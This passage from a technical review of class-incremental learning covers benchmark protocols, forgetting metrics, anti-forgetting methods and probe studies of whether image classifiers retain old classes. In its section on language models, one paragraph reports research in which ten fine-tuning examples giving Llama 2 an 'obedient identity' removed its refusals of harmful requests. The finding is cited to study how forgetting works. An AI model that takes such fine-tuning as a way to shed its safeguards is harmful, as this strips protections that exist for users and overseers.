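Lai and colleagues also calculate that, for a hundred classes in ten stages, estimating the mean to within 10 percentage points would take about 20,000 random orders. This is far too many, since Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees that precision with 95% confidence from 185 orders, however many orders exist. Their concern about the spread is better founded, because three random orders will almost never include the worst one. They propose testing a random order and two chosen by the similarity of the class names, one meant to be easy and one meant to be hard. Many papers, as recently as *Miles* (2026), use the same single order, which comes from shuffling the classes with the random seed 1993. Sharing an order makes methods easier to compare, but a method may do well simply because it suits that order.

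The memory budget sets how many old images a method may replay. Rebuffi and colleagues allowed 2,000 for CIFAR-100 and 20,000 for ImageNet, and *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) treats 2,000 and 20,000 as the defaults for a hundred and a thousand classes. A fixed total of 2,000 allows 200 images per class after ten classes and 20 after a hundred. Other studies allow 20 per class from the beginning, as *Dynamic Feature Learning and Matching for Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) describes. Both rules allow the same number of images after a hundred classes, but the fixed total allows ten times as many after the first ten.

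Some methods also store old copies of the network, which take up memory. The *Survey* calculates that the network usually used for CIFAR-100, with 463,504 weights of four bytes each, takes as much memory as 603 images. DER, which keeps old networks, beat iCaRL by 9.07 percentage points in ten stages when both could store 2,000 images. The lead shrank to 1.74 points when iCaRL could store 7,431 images, which made the two methods' total memory equal.

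Even the number of passes over the data changes the scores. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network with no protection against forgetting on twenty stages of rotated digits. With one pass over each stage, final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, accuracy was 43% and backward transfer was −40 points.

### One method, three settings

No choice changes the scores as much as whether the network learns at test time which stage an image came from. In their comparison of the three settings, van de Ven and colleagues ran the same methods in each. These are the final accuracies on Split MNIST:

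| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| All stages at once | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

EWC, which penalizes weight changes, almost matches training on everything at once if the network is given the stage. When the network isn't given the stage and has to choose among all ten digits, EWC is less than one point better than no protection. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest this is because EWC preserves what the network learned within each stage but never trains it to distinguish digits from different stages. Replay does, because it puts old and new digits in the same training batches.

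*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), an earlier version of the comparison, gave nearly the same figures for EWC (98.6%, 64.0% and 20.0%). Several other papers had reported poor results for EWC even in the task-incremental setting. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute their better result to a wider search over penalty strengths, which led them to values several orders of magnitude larger than usual. A low benchmark score can therefore reflect poor tuning.

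A high task-incremental score can also be easier to achieve than it looks. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the same number of weights among five small networks, one per stage. These networks can't forget anything, because later training never changes them. They scored 99.6% on Split MNIST, slightly better than EWC, and 76.8% on CIFAR-100, where EWC scored 76.3%. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that task-incremental methods should have to beat this baseline. In an extreme case described by Chaudhry and colleagues, each stage contains only one class, so knowing the stage is enough to identify the class.

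### What the metrics leave out

A stage average of 20% accuracy over ten old classes could mean that each class scores 20%, or that two score 100% and eight score zero. Accuracy often differs between classes, as Tamajo and colleagues found for classes with equal numbers of stored images. If someone asks to delete one class, the average doesn't show how well the network recognised that class before the request.

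The forgetting measure also depends on how high accuracy was to begin with. Suppose a second network's rows are 30; 28, 30; and 27, 28, 30. Its forgetting is only 2.5 points, against 49 in the first example, because its accuracy never exceeded 30%. Its final average accuracy is 28.3%, against 55.3%. To capture this failure to learn, Chaudhry and colleagues add a measure called "intransigence", which subtracts the network's accuracy on the newest stage from that of a model trained on all the data so far. If that model scores 85% on stage 3, intransigence there is 55 points for the second network and −1 for the first.

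Accuracy on old classes can also fall without any loss of knowledge, because the test gets harder. After the first of ten stages on CIFAR-100, the network chooses among ten classes, and at the end among a hundred. Rebuffi and colleagues report that their network reached 68.6% when trained on all hundred classes at once. A network that began at 90% could therefore drop by about 20 points even with full access to the old data. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) similarly criticizes the forgetting measure for counting confusion between similar classes as forgetting. One could separate lost knowledge from the harder test by comparing each accuracy with that of a model trained on all classes so far, but this requires retraining at every stage.

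Accuracy also can't fall below zero, so once a class scores zero, its measured forgetting can't grow, whatever later training does to the network. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit, so a class whose logit is just below the highest on every one of its images gets the same zero as a class the network can no longer distinguish.

What counts as a low score also depends on the setting. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith, 2025) divides Tiny-ImageNet into twenty stages of ten classes and treats 10% accuracy as guessing, because the network chooses among ten classes. If it had to choose among all 200, guessing would give 0.5%, and 10% would show that it still recognised some images.

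The benchmarks are artificial in other ways. Old classes never return with new images, whereas a company could keep photographing its longer-serving staff. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that sharply separated stages don't reflect how real-world data change, but defend them as a way to study each difficulty in isolation. They also extend their definitions to streams where old material returns or stages blend gradually. The metrics also count every loss of accuracy as a failure, although Liu and colleagues emphasise that users sometimes want a model to forget.

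### Classes that pretraining already covered

A network that starts from pretrained weights may already have seen classes that the stream presents as new. *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this matters with a method that does no training on the stream. The method freezes a pretrained network, averages its features over the training images of each class, and uses these averages as the output weights. On VTAB, a varied collection of image datasets, it scored about 5% higher than two leading methods that did train on the stream. Because the features never change, the score mainly shows how well pretraining had already separated the classes.

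The *Survey* calls it unfair to compare pretrained networks with those trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, the pretrained method it tested ended at 83.4% accuracy and the best of the others at 58.7%. The *Survey* gives no ImageNet results for the pretrained method, because the network had already trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the ImageNet classes.

One response is to train from scratch, which *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025) describes as common practice for this reason. Another is to remove the overlap before pretraining. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) excluded 389 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and pretrained on the other 611. Pretraining still raised average final accuracy from 46.9% to 66.9% for one method, DER++,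 and from 32.4% to 68.3% for another, PASS, so much of its benefit doesn't depend on having seen the same classes. Pretraining also reversed the ranking of the two methods, so results from scratch may not predict which method works best with a pretrained network.

A third response is to use datasets that differ more from the pretraining data. Zhou and colleagues recommend ImageNet-A, VTAB and two others, and *Miles* states that its six datasets, which include CIFAR-100, CUB, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, avoid leakage because they are not in the pretraining data. This rules out pretraining on the same images but not on the same classes, since ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A both take their classes from ImageNet. A network pretrained on photographs of tigers has already learned about tigers before it sees the drawings of them in ImageNet-R. If someone later asks to delete that class, even a never-trained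 reference with the same pretrained weights may recognise it easily after fitting a new output layer.

Test images that leak into the training data are a separate problem, which *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examines for ImageNet. In one group of 11 leaked images with matching labels, a standard network classified every image correctly, 19.6 percentage points above its usual accuracy. Eleven images out of 50,000 barely change the overall score, but the number of leaked images can vary between pretraining collections, which makes comparisons between models less fair.

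Critics have also found that a pretrained network can do well if it adapts only to the first stage and then uses class averages for the rest. In *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024) confirmed that this is a strong baseline, but they often still found a significant benefit from training on the whole stream across many datasets. They were more sceptical about why the trained methods work. One such method, L2P, selects a few small sets of trainable inputs to suit each image. Removing the selection step changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 85.0% to 86.5%, which is within the variation between runs. They attribute much of the success of such methods to how few weights they train, which limits how much the network can forget.

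## How much forgetting can current methods prevent?

Most methods against forgetting add terms to the loss that the network minimises while it learns new classes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, fitted several of them into one formula:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha \, D_{\text{out}} + \beta \, D_{\text{weights}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss on the new images. $D_{\text{out}}$ measures how far the network's outputs are from a reference, such as the correct labels of stored old images, and $D_{\text{weights}}$ measures how far its weights have moved from their earlier values. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. Other methods add parts to the network for each stage or freeze nearly all of it.

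In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues ran many of these methods on Split CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Every network had the same early layers, pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen, and the replay methods could store 100 images per class.

| Method | Final accuracy, stage given | Final accuracy, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 61.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| LwF | 78.6% | 25.6% |
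| Plain replay | 76.4% | 37.6% |
| iCaRL | – | 37.8% |
| Generative classifier | – | 46.8% |
| Joint training on all stages | 78.8% | 49.8% |

These scores are low by current standards, but because they come from one protocol, the rows are comparable with each other.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, gives every weight $\theta_i$ an importance $\Omega_i$ at the end of a stage. During the next stage it adds a penalty to the loss:

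$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2, \qquad \Omega_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over the images of the stage that just ended. EWC can then discard those images and keep only the old weights and their importances.

For a weight in the output layer, the gradient is the error $p(o \mid x) - \mathbb{1}[o = y]$ times a feature, so importance grows with the square of the error. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) points out that this error nearly vanishes once the network has learned an image well. EWC therefore gives less protection to the weights that recognise an image as the network learns it better. In the earlier three-feature example, the old image starts with scores of 3 and 0, which give its class a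 probability of 0.95, and the weights on its two active features get an importance of about 0.002. If training had continued until the scores were 6 and 0, the importance would have been 0.000006.

Liu and Chang's remedy, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every logit when computing the importances. The old image's class then appears to have a probability of only 0.05, and the importance rises to 0.91. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-100 in ten equal stages without stored images. Final accuracy was 9% without protection, 10.6% with EWC, and 29.4% with EWC-DR. When the first stage contained fifty classes and five stages of ten followed, EWC reached 14.6% and EWC-DR reached 50.2%.

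*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) attributes the flaw to EWC's penalty, which approximates keeping the loss on each old image constant. A small change to the weights hardly affects the loss on a well-learned image, so that image contributes little to the penalty. Wiest divides each image's contribution by the squared size of its error, which works for any differentiable loss. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

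That gain is far smaller than Liu and Chang's, but the datasets differ, and the strength of the EWC baseline may differ too. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that papers rarely explain how they compute the importances, and that the most common of the several versions in use is a crude approximation. Liu and Chang's pseudocode averages the gradient over a batch and then squares it, whereas the formula averages the squares. Two images with gradients of 1 and −1 would give an importance of 0 under the pseudocode and 1 under the formula.

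Even a better penalty doesn't train the network to distinguish old classes from new ones. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect this may require either replay or a stored template for each class to compare inputs with at test time.

### Distillation from the previous network

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem proposed in 2016, keeps a copy of the network from before the new stage. It passes every new image $x'$ through both networks and penalises differences between their outputs for the old classes:

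$$L = -\log p(y \mid x') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{o \in \text{old}} q_{\text{old}}(o \mid x') \log q(o \mid x')$$

Here $q$ and $q_{\text{old}}$ are the current and previous networks' softmax probabilities over the old classes alone. Suppose the previous version of the door classifier is given a photograph of person 14 and, choosing among the original ten people, assigns a probability of 0.7 to person 3 and 0.1 to person 7. The updated network must learn to identify person 14 while still rating person 3 seven times as likely as person 7. Photographs of newcomers therefore help the network retain what it learned about the original ten, even though the company no longer has pictures of them.

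In this form, LwF preserves the old classes' scores relative to each other but not relative to the new ones. Subtracting 5 from every old logit leaves $q$ unchanged, so the penalty doesn't change either. If the softmax also covered the new classes, the previous network would give them a target of zero, and the penalty would push down the probability of the correct label.

In the 2022 comparison, LwF almost matched joint training when the network was given the stage, but reached only half of joint training's accuracy when it wasn't. Liu and Chang tested a variant, LwF-MC, on CIFAR-100 with fifty classes first and then five stages of ten. Its average incremental accuracy was 45.9%, against 63.8% for EWC-DR and 58.6% for iCaRL with 20 stored images per class. A penalty method like EWC-DR, which stores no images, can therefore beat an older replay method, at least in a split that rewards protecting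 a large first stage.

### Replay

Plain replay minimises a weighted sum of two losses, which Tamajo and colleagues write as

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{stored}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{new}}$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to ½. Half of every batch then consists of old images, however few the buffer holds. In the last of ten stages on CIFAR-100, the network would still see each new class nine times as often as each old one, because ten new classes share one half of the batch and ninety old classes share the other.

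iCaRL combines replay with distillation and classifies in a different way. It stores images whose average features are close to the average of their whole class. At test time it ignores the output layer and picks the class whose stored images have the nearest average features $\mu_o$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_o \lVert h(x) - \mu_o \rVert$$

The current network recomputes these averages, so they shift as the features drift. Liu and Chang compared both ways of classifying, with 20 images per class and ten stages of five classes after an initial fifty. Average incremental accuracy was 48.7% with the output layer and 54.2% with the nearest average. Choosing the images carefully seems to matter less, since Tamajo and colleagues cite several studies in which random images from each class did about as well.

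DER++ (short for "dark experience replay") also stores the logits $z^{\text{old}}$ that the network gave each image when it entered the buffer. As Adhikari and colleagues write it, the loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z(x) - z^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

Both averages are taken over the buffer. The stored logits contain more information than the label. A photograph of person 7 might have scored 6 for person 7, 4 for person 3 and −2 for person 5, which indicates that persons 7 and 3 look alike. Because the penalty applies to the logits themselves, it also increases when the logits of all old classes fall by the same amount.

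More elaborate uses of the buffer don't always beat plain replay, which trains on the stored images together with the new ones. A-GEM uses the stored images only to block training steps that would increase the loss on them. It scored 20.4% in the 2022 class-incremental test, against 37.6% for plain replay with the same buffer.

A larger buffer can also make complicated methods unnecessary. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) varied the number of stored CIFAR-100 images from 20 per class to all 500. With plenty of memory, its own method overtook methods that expand the network. That method takes about as long to train as plain replay, and a fifth as long as FOSTER, one of the network-expanding methods.

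### Correcting the output layer

Even with replay, new classes tend to get scores that are too high. The two-number correction by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, replaces each new class's logit $z_o$ with $a z_o + b$ and fits $a$ and $b$ on a small balanced set of held-out images. Weight aligning (WA) needs no held-out images. After each stage, it multiplies the new classes' output weights by

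$$\gamma = \frac{\text{average length of the old classes' weight vectors}}{\text{average length of the new classes' weight vectors}}$$

so that the new classes no longer get higher scores merely because their weight vectors are longer.

*REDAR* (2026) compares such methods on CIFAR-100, with half of the classes learned first and the rest in ten stages. It reports an average accuracy of 45.4% for iCaRL, 57.8% for WA, 61.2% for LUCIR and 61.5% for its own method, against 72.9% for joint training. The 2026 method is 0.3 points better on this test than LUCIR, which dates from 2019 and removes the effect of length by comparing only the directions of features and weights.

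### Expanding the network

DER, which despite its name has nothing to do with DER++, trains a new feature extractor at every stage and freezes the earlier ones. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, describe the procedure. After stage $t$, the classifier uses the features of all the extractors side by side:

$$h(x) = [f_1(x);\, f_2(x);\, \dots;\, f_t(x)]$$

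The training loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary classification loss over all classes so far, computed on new and stored images. The second comes from an auxiliary classifier that uses only the newest extractor and chooses among the new classes plus a single label for all old classes. This encourages the extractor to learn how new classes differ from old ones.

Freezing the old extractors stops their features from drifting, but also stops them from learning features they missed. If the first extractor recognised person 3 by their glasses alone, it can never learn anything more about that face. The newest extractor has to learn whatever distinguishes person 3 from person 14 using only a few stored photographs of person 3. On a dataset of bird species, Zhang and colleagues found that DER mistook old species for new ones more often when the two shared more attributes.

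CPNS shifts an image's new features towards the nearest competing class and penalises the network if it still gives the original answer, so correct answers have to depend on the new features. Adding CPNS to DER raised its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.4% to 66.5%. Adding it to BitFea, a stronger method that also expands the network, raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.8%.

DER's network grows with every stage. On a hundred ImageNet classes, it has 55.9 million weights after five stages and 111.7 million after ten, according to *Reducing Class-wise Confusion for Incremental Learning with Disentangled Manifolds* (2025). FOSTER limits this growth by compressing the enlarged network after each stage.

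### Frozen pretrained networks

Another way to avoid drift is to start from a network that already has good features and change them very little. Prompt methods such as CPrompt freeze a pretrained transformer and train only a few extra input vectors. CL-LoRA instead trains small matrices that modify the frozen layers. The table compares both with methods that train from scratch, all on CIFAR-100 split into ten equal stages.

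| Method | Pretrained | Stored images | Final accuracy | Average incremental accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | no | none | 9.1% | 26.3% | the 2023 *Survey* |
| EWC | no | none | 10.6% | 27.9% | Liu and Chang |
| EWC-DR | no | none | 29.4% | 46.0% | Liu and Chang |
| FOSTER | no | 2,000 | 62.2% | 74.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DER | no | 2,000 | 64.4% | 75.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
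| BitFea with CPNS | no | 2,000 | 70.8% | 79.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CPrompt | yes | none | 87.5% | 92.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CL-LoRA | yes | none | 88.3% | 92.4% | Zhang and colleagues |

The DER scores match those in *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* to the last digit, so the two papers probably report the same runs. That paper's own method, TagFex, reached 68.2%.

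A single network trained jointly from scratch scored 68.6% in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments and 72.9% in *REDAR*'s. BitFea with CPNS comes close to these scores, but they aren't an upper limit for it, because a network with ten extractors has far more weights. The pretrained networks' lead isn't due only to less forgetting, since pretraining would raise their joint accuracy too.

With fixed features, a classifier doesn't need gradient training. It can store the average features of each class and assign each input to the class with the nearest average, as in the test by Zhou and colleagues described earlier. The generative classifier in the 2022 comparison is more elaborate and uses a separate model of each class's features. It reached 46.8% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for joint training, although it used more weights.

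A closed-form classifier finds the best output weights in a single calculation. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Exact Forgetting Services in Pre-Trained-Model-based Continual Learning*, minimise the squared error plus a penalty $\gamma$ on large weights. If $f_j$ is the feature vector of image $j$, written as a row, and $y_j$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the solution is

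$$W = \Big(\sum_j f_j^\top f_j + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} \sum_j f_j^\top y_j$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Both sums simply grow as images arrive, so the system can store the two totals and discard the images. The order doesn't matter, and training in ten stages gives exactly the same $W$ as training on everything at once. (The same property makes it possible to subtract images later.)

In the three-feature example, with $\gamma$ close to zero, learning only the old image gives its class the weights $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The new image would score ½ for the old class under these weights. Learning the new image as well changes the old class's weights to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$, so the new image scores 0 for that class and the old image still scores 1. The stored totals contain enough information about the old image to correct the weights without changing its score.

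Accuracy on old classes can still fall with a closed-form classifier. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) tested RanPAC, which applies such a classifier to random combinations of pretrained features. Its accuracy on the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 dropped by 7.3 points between the first and last of ten stages, the smallest drop among the methods compared. Since a closed-form classifier loses nothing by learning in stages, this drop should come from choosing among a hundred classes instead of ten.

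Other recent pretrained methods score similarly. *Miles* reports an average accuracy of 93.9% and forgetting of 3.1% on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Its accuracy is 0.9 points higher than that of the next best method it tested.

### Why some classes fade more than others

These scores are averages, and Tamajo and colleagues found that some classes can be forgotten much more than others even under equal replay. In both of their datasets, they stored 40, 100 or 200 of each class's 500 training images, which is more than most benchmarks allow. On average, the share of original accuracy lost was 0.25 to 0.28 higher in the more forgotten half of the classes than in the other half. In 12% of the stages they sampled, the least forgotten class did slightly better than when the network first learned it.

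Their best predictor, mentioned earlier, compares two gradients for each old class. Let $g$ be the gradient over all the class's original training images and $g_{\text{stored}}$ the gradient over the stored ones. At each step, the interference is

$$-\frac{(g_{\text{stored}} - g)\cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

and the predictor adds this up over training, weighted by the class's share of each batch. Suppose that, for some weight, the full set of images has a gradient of 1 but the stored images have a gradient of only 0.2, because the network has nearly memorised them. The interference is then 0.8. The stored images call for little correction while the network is getting worse at recognising the rest of the class.

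Tamajo and colleagues combined this quantity with the push from new images on the class's output weights and with the same mismatch for all other old classes. On stages held out from fitting, the combination's ranking of the classes had an average rank correlation with actual forgetting of 0.88 to 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 to 0.77 on Tiny-ImageNet. Its estimate of the share lost was off by 0.06 to 0.10 on average. Measurements from early in a stage worked almost as well as those from the whole stage.

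This explains forgetting better than it predicts it. Calculating $g$ requires all of a class's original images, and a system that relies on replay usually hasn't kept them all. $g$ also depends on which classes come next. Tamajo and colleagues repeated some stages with the same initial network and stored images but different new classes. The mismatch for an old class tended to be larger when the new classes pushed harder against it, with average rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. They suggest storing more images of vulnerable classes, but acknowledge that those classes may be impossible to identify when choosing what to store.

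### What the methods carry forward

Whether a score of 4% on class 7 is unusual therefore depends on the training method. It would be normal for a network trained with EWC. With replay, class 7 could be one of the classes that happened to be forgotten most. With CL-LoRA, whose final accuracy averages 88%, the score would be unusual enough to need an explanation.

Methods that prevent forgetting also carry information about old classes into later stages, sometimes after the original images are gone. Suppose the company deletes every photograph of person 7 and then uses LwF to add ten more newcomers. The previous network still gives each newcomer some probability of being person 7, and the loss trains the updated network to reproduce those probabilities. A closed-form classifier retains information about person 7 more directly, because one column of its second total is the sum of the feature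 vectors from all of that person's photographs.

Replay can even restore accuracy that a network has lost. Adhikari and colleagues trained a network on groups of Tiny-ImageNet classes using DER++, then applied various unlearning methods to one group. Accuracy fell sharply on another group that they had not tried to remove. It partly recovered when the network later learned new classes, because the replay buffer still held images of that group.

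## Is a class that scores near zero gone from the network?

The door classifier's 4% accuracy on class 7 measures only its final answers. Researchers test what the earlier layers still encode about the class by fitting a new output layer, or by briefly retraining the network on the class and measuring how fast its accuracy recovers. Both methods can overstate how much the network remembers.

### Fitting a new output layer

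To fit a linear probe to the door classifier, the engineer freezes the features, trains a new output layer on labelled photographs of the original ten employees, and tests it on other photographs of the same people.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used this procedure to define forgetting in the features. If $P_{i,j}$ is the probe's accuracy on the classes of stage $j$ after the network has trained on stage $i$, then

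$$\text{representation forgetting} = P_{j,j} - P_{i,j}$$

They use a probe because features can change without losing information. If later training only shuffled the order of the features, the old output weights would multiply the wrong numbers and accuracy could fall to chance, but a newly trained output layer would restore it fully.

A high probe score shows that a network's features separate a class from others, but the network may not have learned those features from that class. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe recognised 98.2% of CIFAR-10 airplane images using the features of a network trained on all ten classes, and 45.1% using those of a network never trained on airplanes. Features that distinguish birds from ships also help identify airplanes, and the probe learns from labelled airplane images. The evidence that a network has retained what it learned from a class is therefore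 the gap between its probe score and that of a network never trained on the class.

A low probe score isn't conclusive either, because the information may still be in the network in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The engineer also needs photographs of person 7 to fit the probe, and the company may have deleted them.

### Measuring how fast a class returns

In a relearning test, researchers continue training the network on some old data and count the examples or steps it needs to reach a given accuracy. Ebbinghaus measured his own memory similarly in 1885, by how much faster he relearned a list than he had first learned it. Palit and colleagues note that researchers in the 1980s found that small neural networks also relearned faster than they had first learned.

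Unlike a probe, relearning can change every layer, so it can restore information that a linear classifier can't reach. But it also teaches the network something new. If class 7 returns to 80% accuracy after 20 training steps, and a reference network never trained on that class reaches 80% in 25, the quick recovery is only weak evidence that the first network retained the class.

Davari and colleagues tested a quick form of recovery that changes no weights. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten stages with a loss that pulls images of the same class together. They averaged the features of five images from each old class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. Accuracy on the first ten classes was 48.0%, compared with 20.8% for an ordinarily trained network using its old output layer. This shows the features were still useful, but a network with good general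 features would also be able to classify images fairly well from five examples of a class it had never seen.

### Features that outlast accuracy

Davari and colleagues ran their main experiments in the task-incremental setting, in which the network only has to choose among the ten classes of one stage. The table shows accuracy on the first ten CIFAR-100 classes after all ten stages. Each network initially scored about 82% on these classes.

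| Training method | Network's own output layer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| LwF | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3% | 76.0% |

The methods differ by 40 points at the output but by only 11 in the probe. So although an unprotected network seems to have lost nearly everything about its first classes, its features are almost as useful for those classes as the features of a network that kept rehearsing them.

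Davari and colleagues also repeated the two-stage CIFAR-10 experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues, who had found that the layers near the output changed most. In the ResNet, the last block's features changed a great deal during the second stage, with a before-and-after similarity score of only 0.22, but they still largely separated the same classes. The accuracy of a probe on that block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, while the network's own accuracy fell from about 85% to 64%.

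In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on CIFAR-100 in ten stages and found that new output layers recovered most of the lost accuracy. When they kept the old output layer and instead rotated, shifted and uniformly rescaled the changed features to match the original ones, they recovered about half as much. So the damage came partly from the whole arrangement of features moving and partly from its shape changing.

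Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, looked for smaller pieces of information than whole classes. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's features as a larger set of units that are mostly inactive and tend to respond to recurring visual patterns. After the next training stage, many of the units that had been active for the old images were inactive. A linear map fitted from the new features back to the old ones reactivated a large share of these units. With LwF, the map worked almost equally well however many stages followed, but with plain training it worked less well as more stages followed.

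They found no unit that was completely lost, but a unit counted as lost only if a classifier could not predict its activity at all. Fitting the map also requires old images and the old network's features for them, so any network with good general features might be able to supply some of the recovered patterns.

### The same network without the class

All these studies gave the network the stage at test time, and Davari and colleagues list this as a limitation. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, raised a more basic objection. A probe can score well on a class before the network has trained on it, so a small drop afterwards may be most of what that training added. They therefore measure forgetting relative to the gain:

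$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{P_{j,j} - P_{i,j}}{P_{j,j} - P_{j-1,j}}$$

Suppose a probe scores 70% before a training stage, 85% right after it and 71% at the end of training. It has lost only 14 points, but that is 93% of what it gained during the stage. If the network's own output rises from 20% to 85% and then falls to 22%, it has lost 63 points, or 97% of its gain. The relative losses are nearly the same even though the absolute losses are very different.

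This is roughly what Hess and colleagues found when they trained an unprotected network on nineteen stages of five classes from MiniImageNet, a collection of a hundred ImageNet classes. The features lost almost everything they had gained from a stage, just as the output did. The first few stages seemed to be exceptions, so the researchers trained more networks on the same sequence with one stage left out. Right after a stage, a probe on the network that had trained on it scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a probe on the network that had skipped it. By the end, the gap was 0.1 to 2.3 points, about the size of the measurement error. The network could also have learned the information that survived from the early stages from the other stages.

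This is the strongest evidence against the idea that forgetting is mostly a loss of access, because it uses the right comparison. Anthes and colleagues had considered the same objection, but their baseline was the probe's score just before the stage, which is too low because later stages also improve the features. However, Hess and colleagues found that LwF kept some information specific to the omitted stage. Their measure is also fairly coarse, since two networks can have equal probe accuracy on five classes and still differ in what they learned about each.

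Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, trained networks on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five more groups of 100, storing 20 images per old class. After each stage, they froze the features and retrained the output layer on the full training data for all 1,000 classes. With plain fine-tuning and with iCaRL, accuracy on the first 500 classes still fell well below its starting level. Accuracy on each later group peaked when the network trained on that group and then dropped. Because the output layer had been retrained on the full data, the features themselves must have become worse. Five other methods kept their features almost unchanged but learned little from the new classes.

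Lanzillotta and colleagues used a probe over all classes and found that a small replay buffer was usually enough to keep old classes separable in the features. The old classes were less separable in a variant with only ten features, trained on CIFAR-100 in four stages with 5% of the old data replayed. In the class-incremental setting, the network's own accuracy on old classes fell by 52.3 points and the probe's by 26.2, so about half of the loss remained after fitting a new output layer.

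*Putting a Face to Forgetting* suggests why sharing an output layer makes the features worse. Every new image has a target of zero for every old class. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the resulting gradient pushes the features away from the directions the old classes' output weights depend on. Training on newcomers would therefore lower person 7's score partly by changing the features that used to produce it.

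### Facts that only seem forgotten

Language models provide clearer evidence of hidden knowledge because researchers can test them on facts that a model could not work out from general ability alone. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call a loss of performance "spurious forgetting" when the underlying knowledge survives.

The experiment began with Llama 2, a chat model that refused every harmful request in a test. Training on ten examples that gave the model a new, fully obedient identity reduced its refusal rate to zero. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This quick recovery suggests that the network had kept some of its earlier safety training, but refusing is a single habit, and a capable model might learn it from ten examples even without that training.

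Their main experiment avoids that problem. They trained a model on 100,000 invented biographies, each with facts such as a birthday, an employer and a university. They taught it to answer questions about these people and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the old people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies taken during those first 150 steps and still 96% for copies taken at the end of training on the new people. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining couldn't have supplied these answers and must have restored the model's ability to use facts it already stored.

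Such a test is harder to design for image classes. If the engineer retrains the door classifier on half of the photographs of person 7, recognizing the other half proves little, because both halves show the same face. A closer equivalent would be to retrain on persons 1 to 6 and test whether the classifier also recognizes person 7 again.

### A collapse that partly reverses

In the experiment described earlier, where recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly eroded, Palit and colleagues divided the possible answers into two halves. The model learned 2,000 biographies with answers from the first half (set A) and 2,000 with answers from the second (set B), and then 500 new biographies with answers from the second half only. At the worst point, the model correctly recalled only 12% of the facts in A. But when only answers from the first half were allowed, it ranked the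 right one highest for 86% of those facts.

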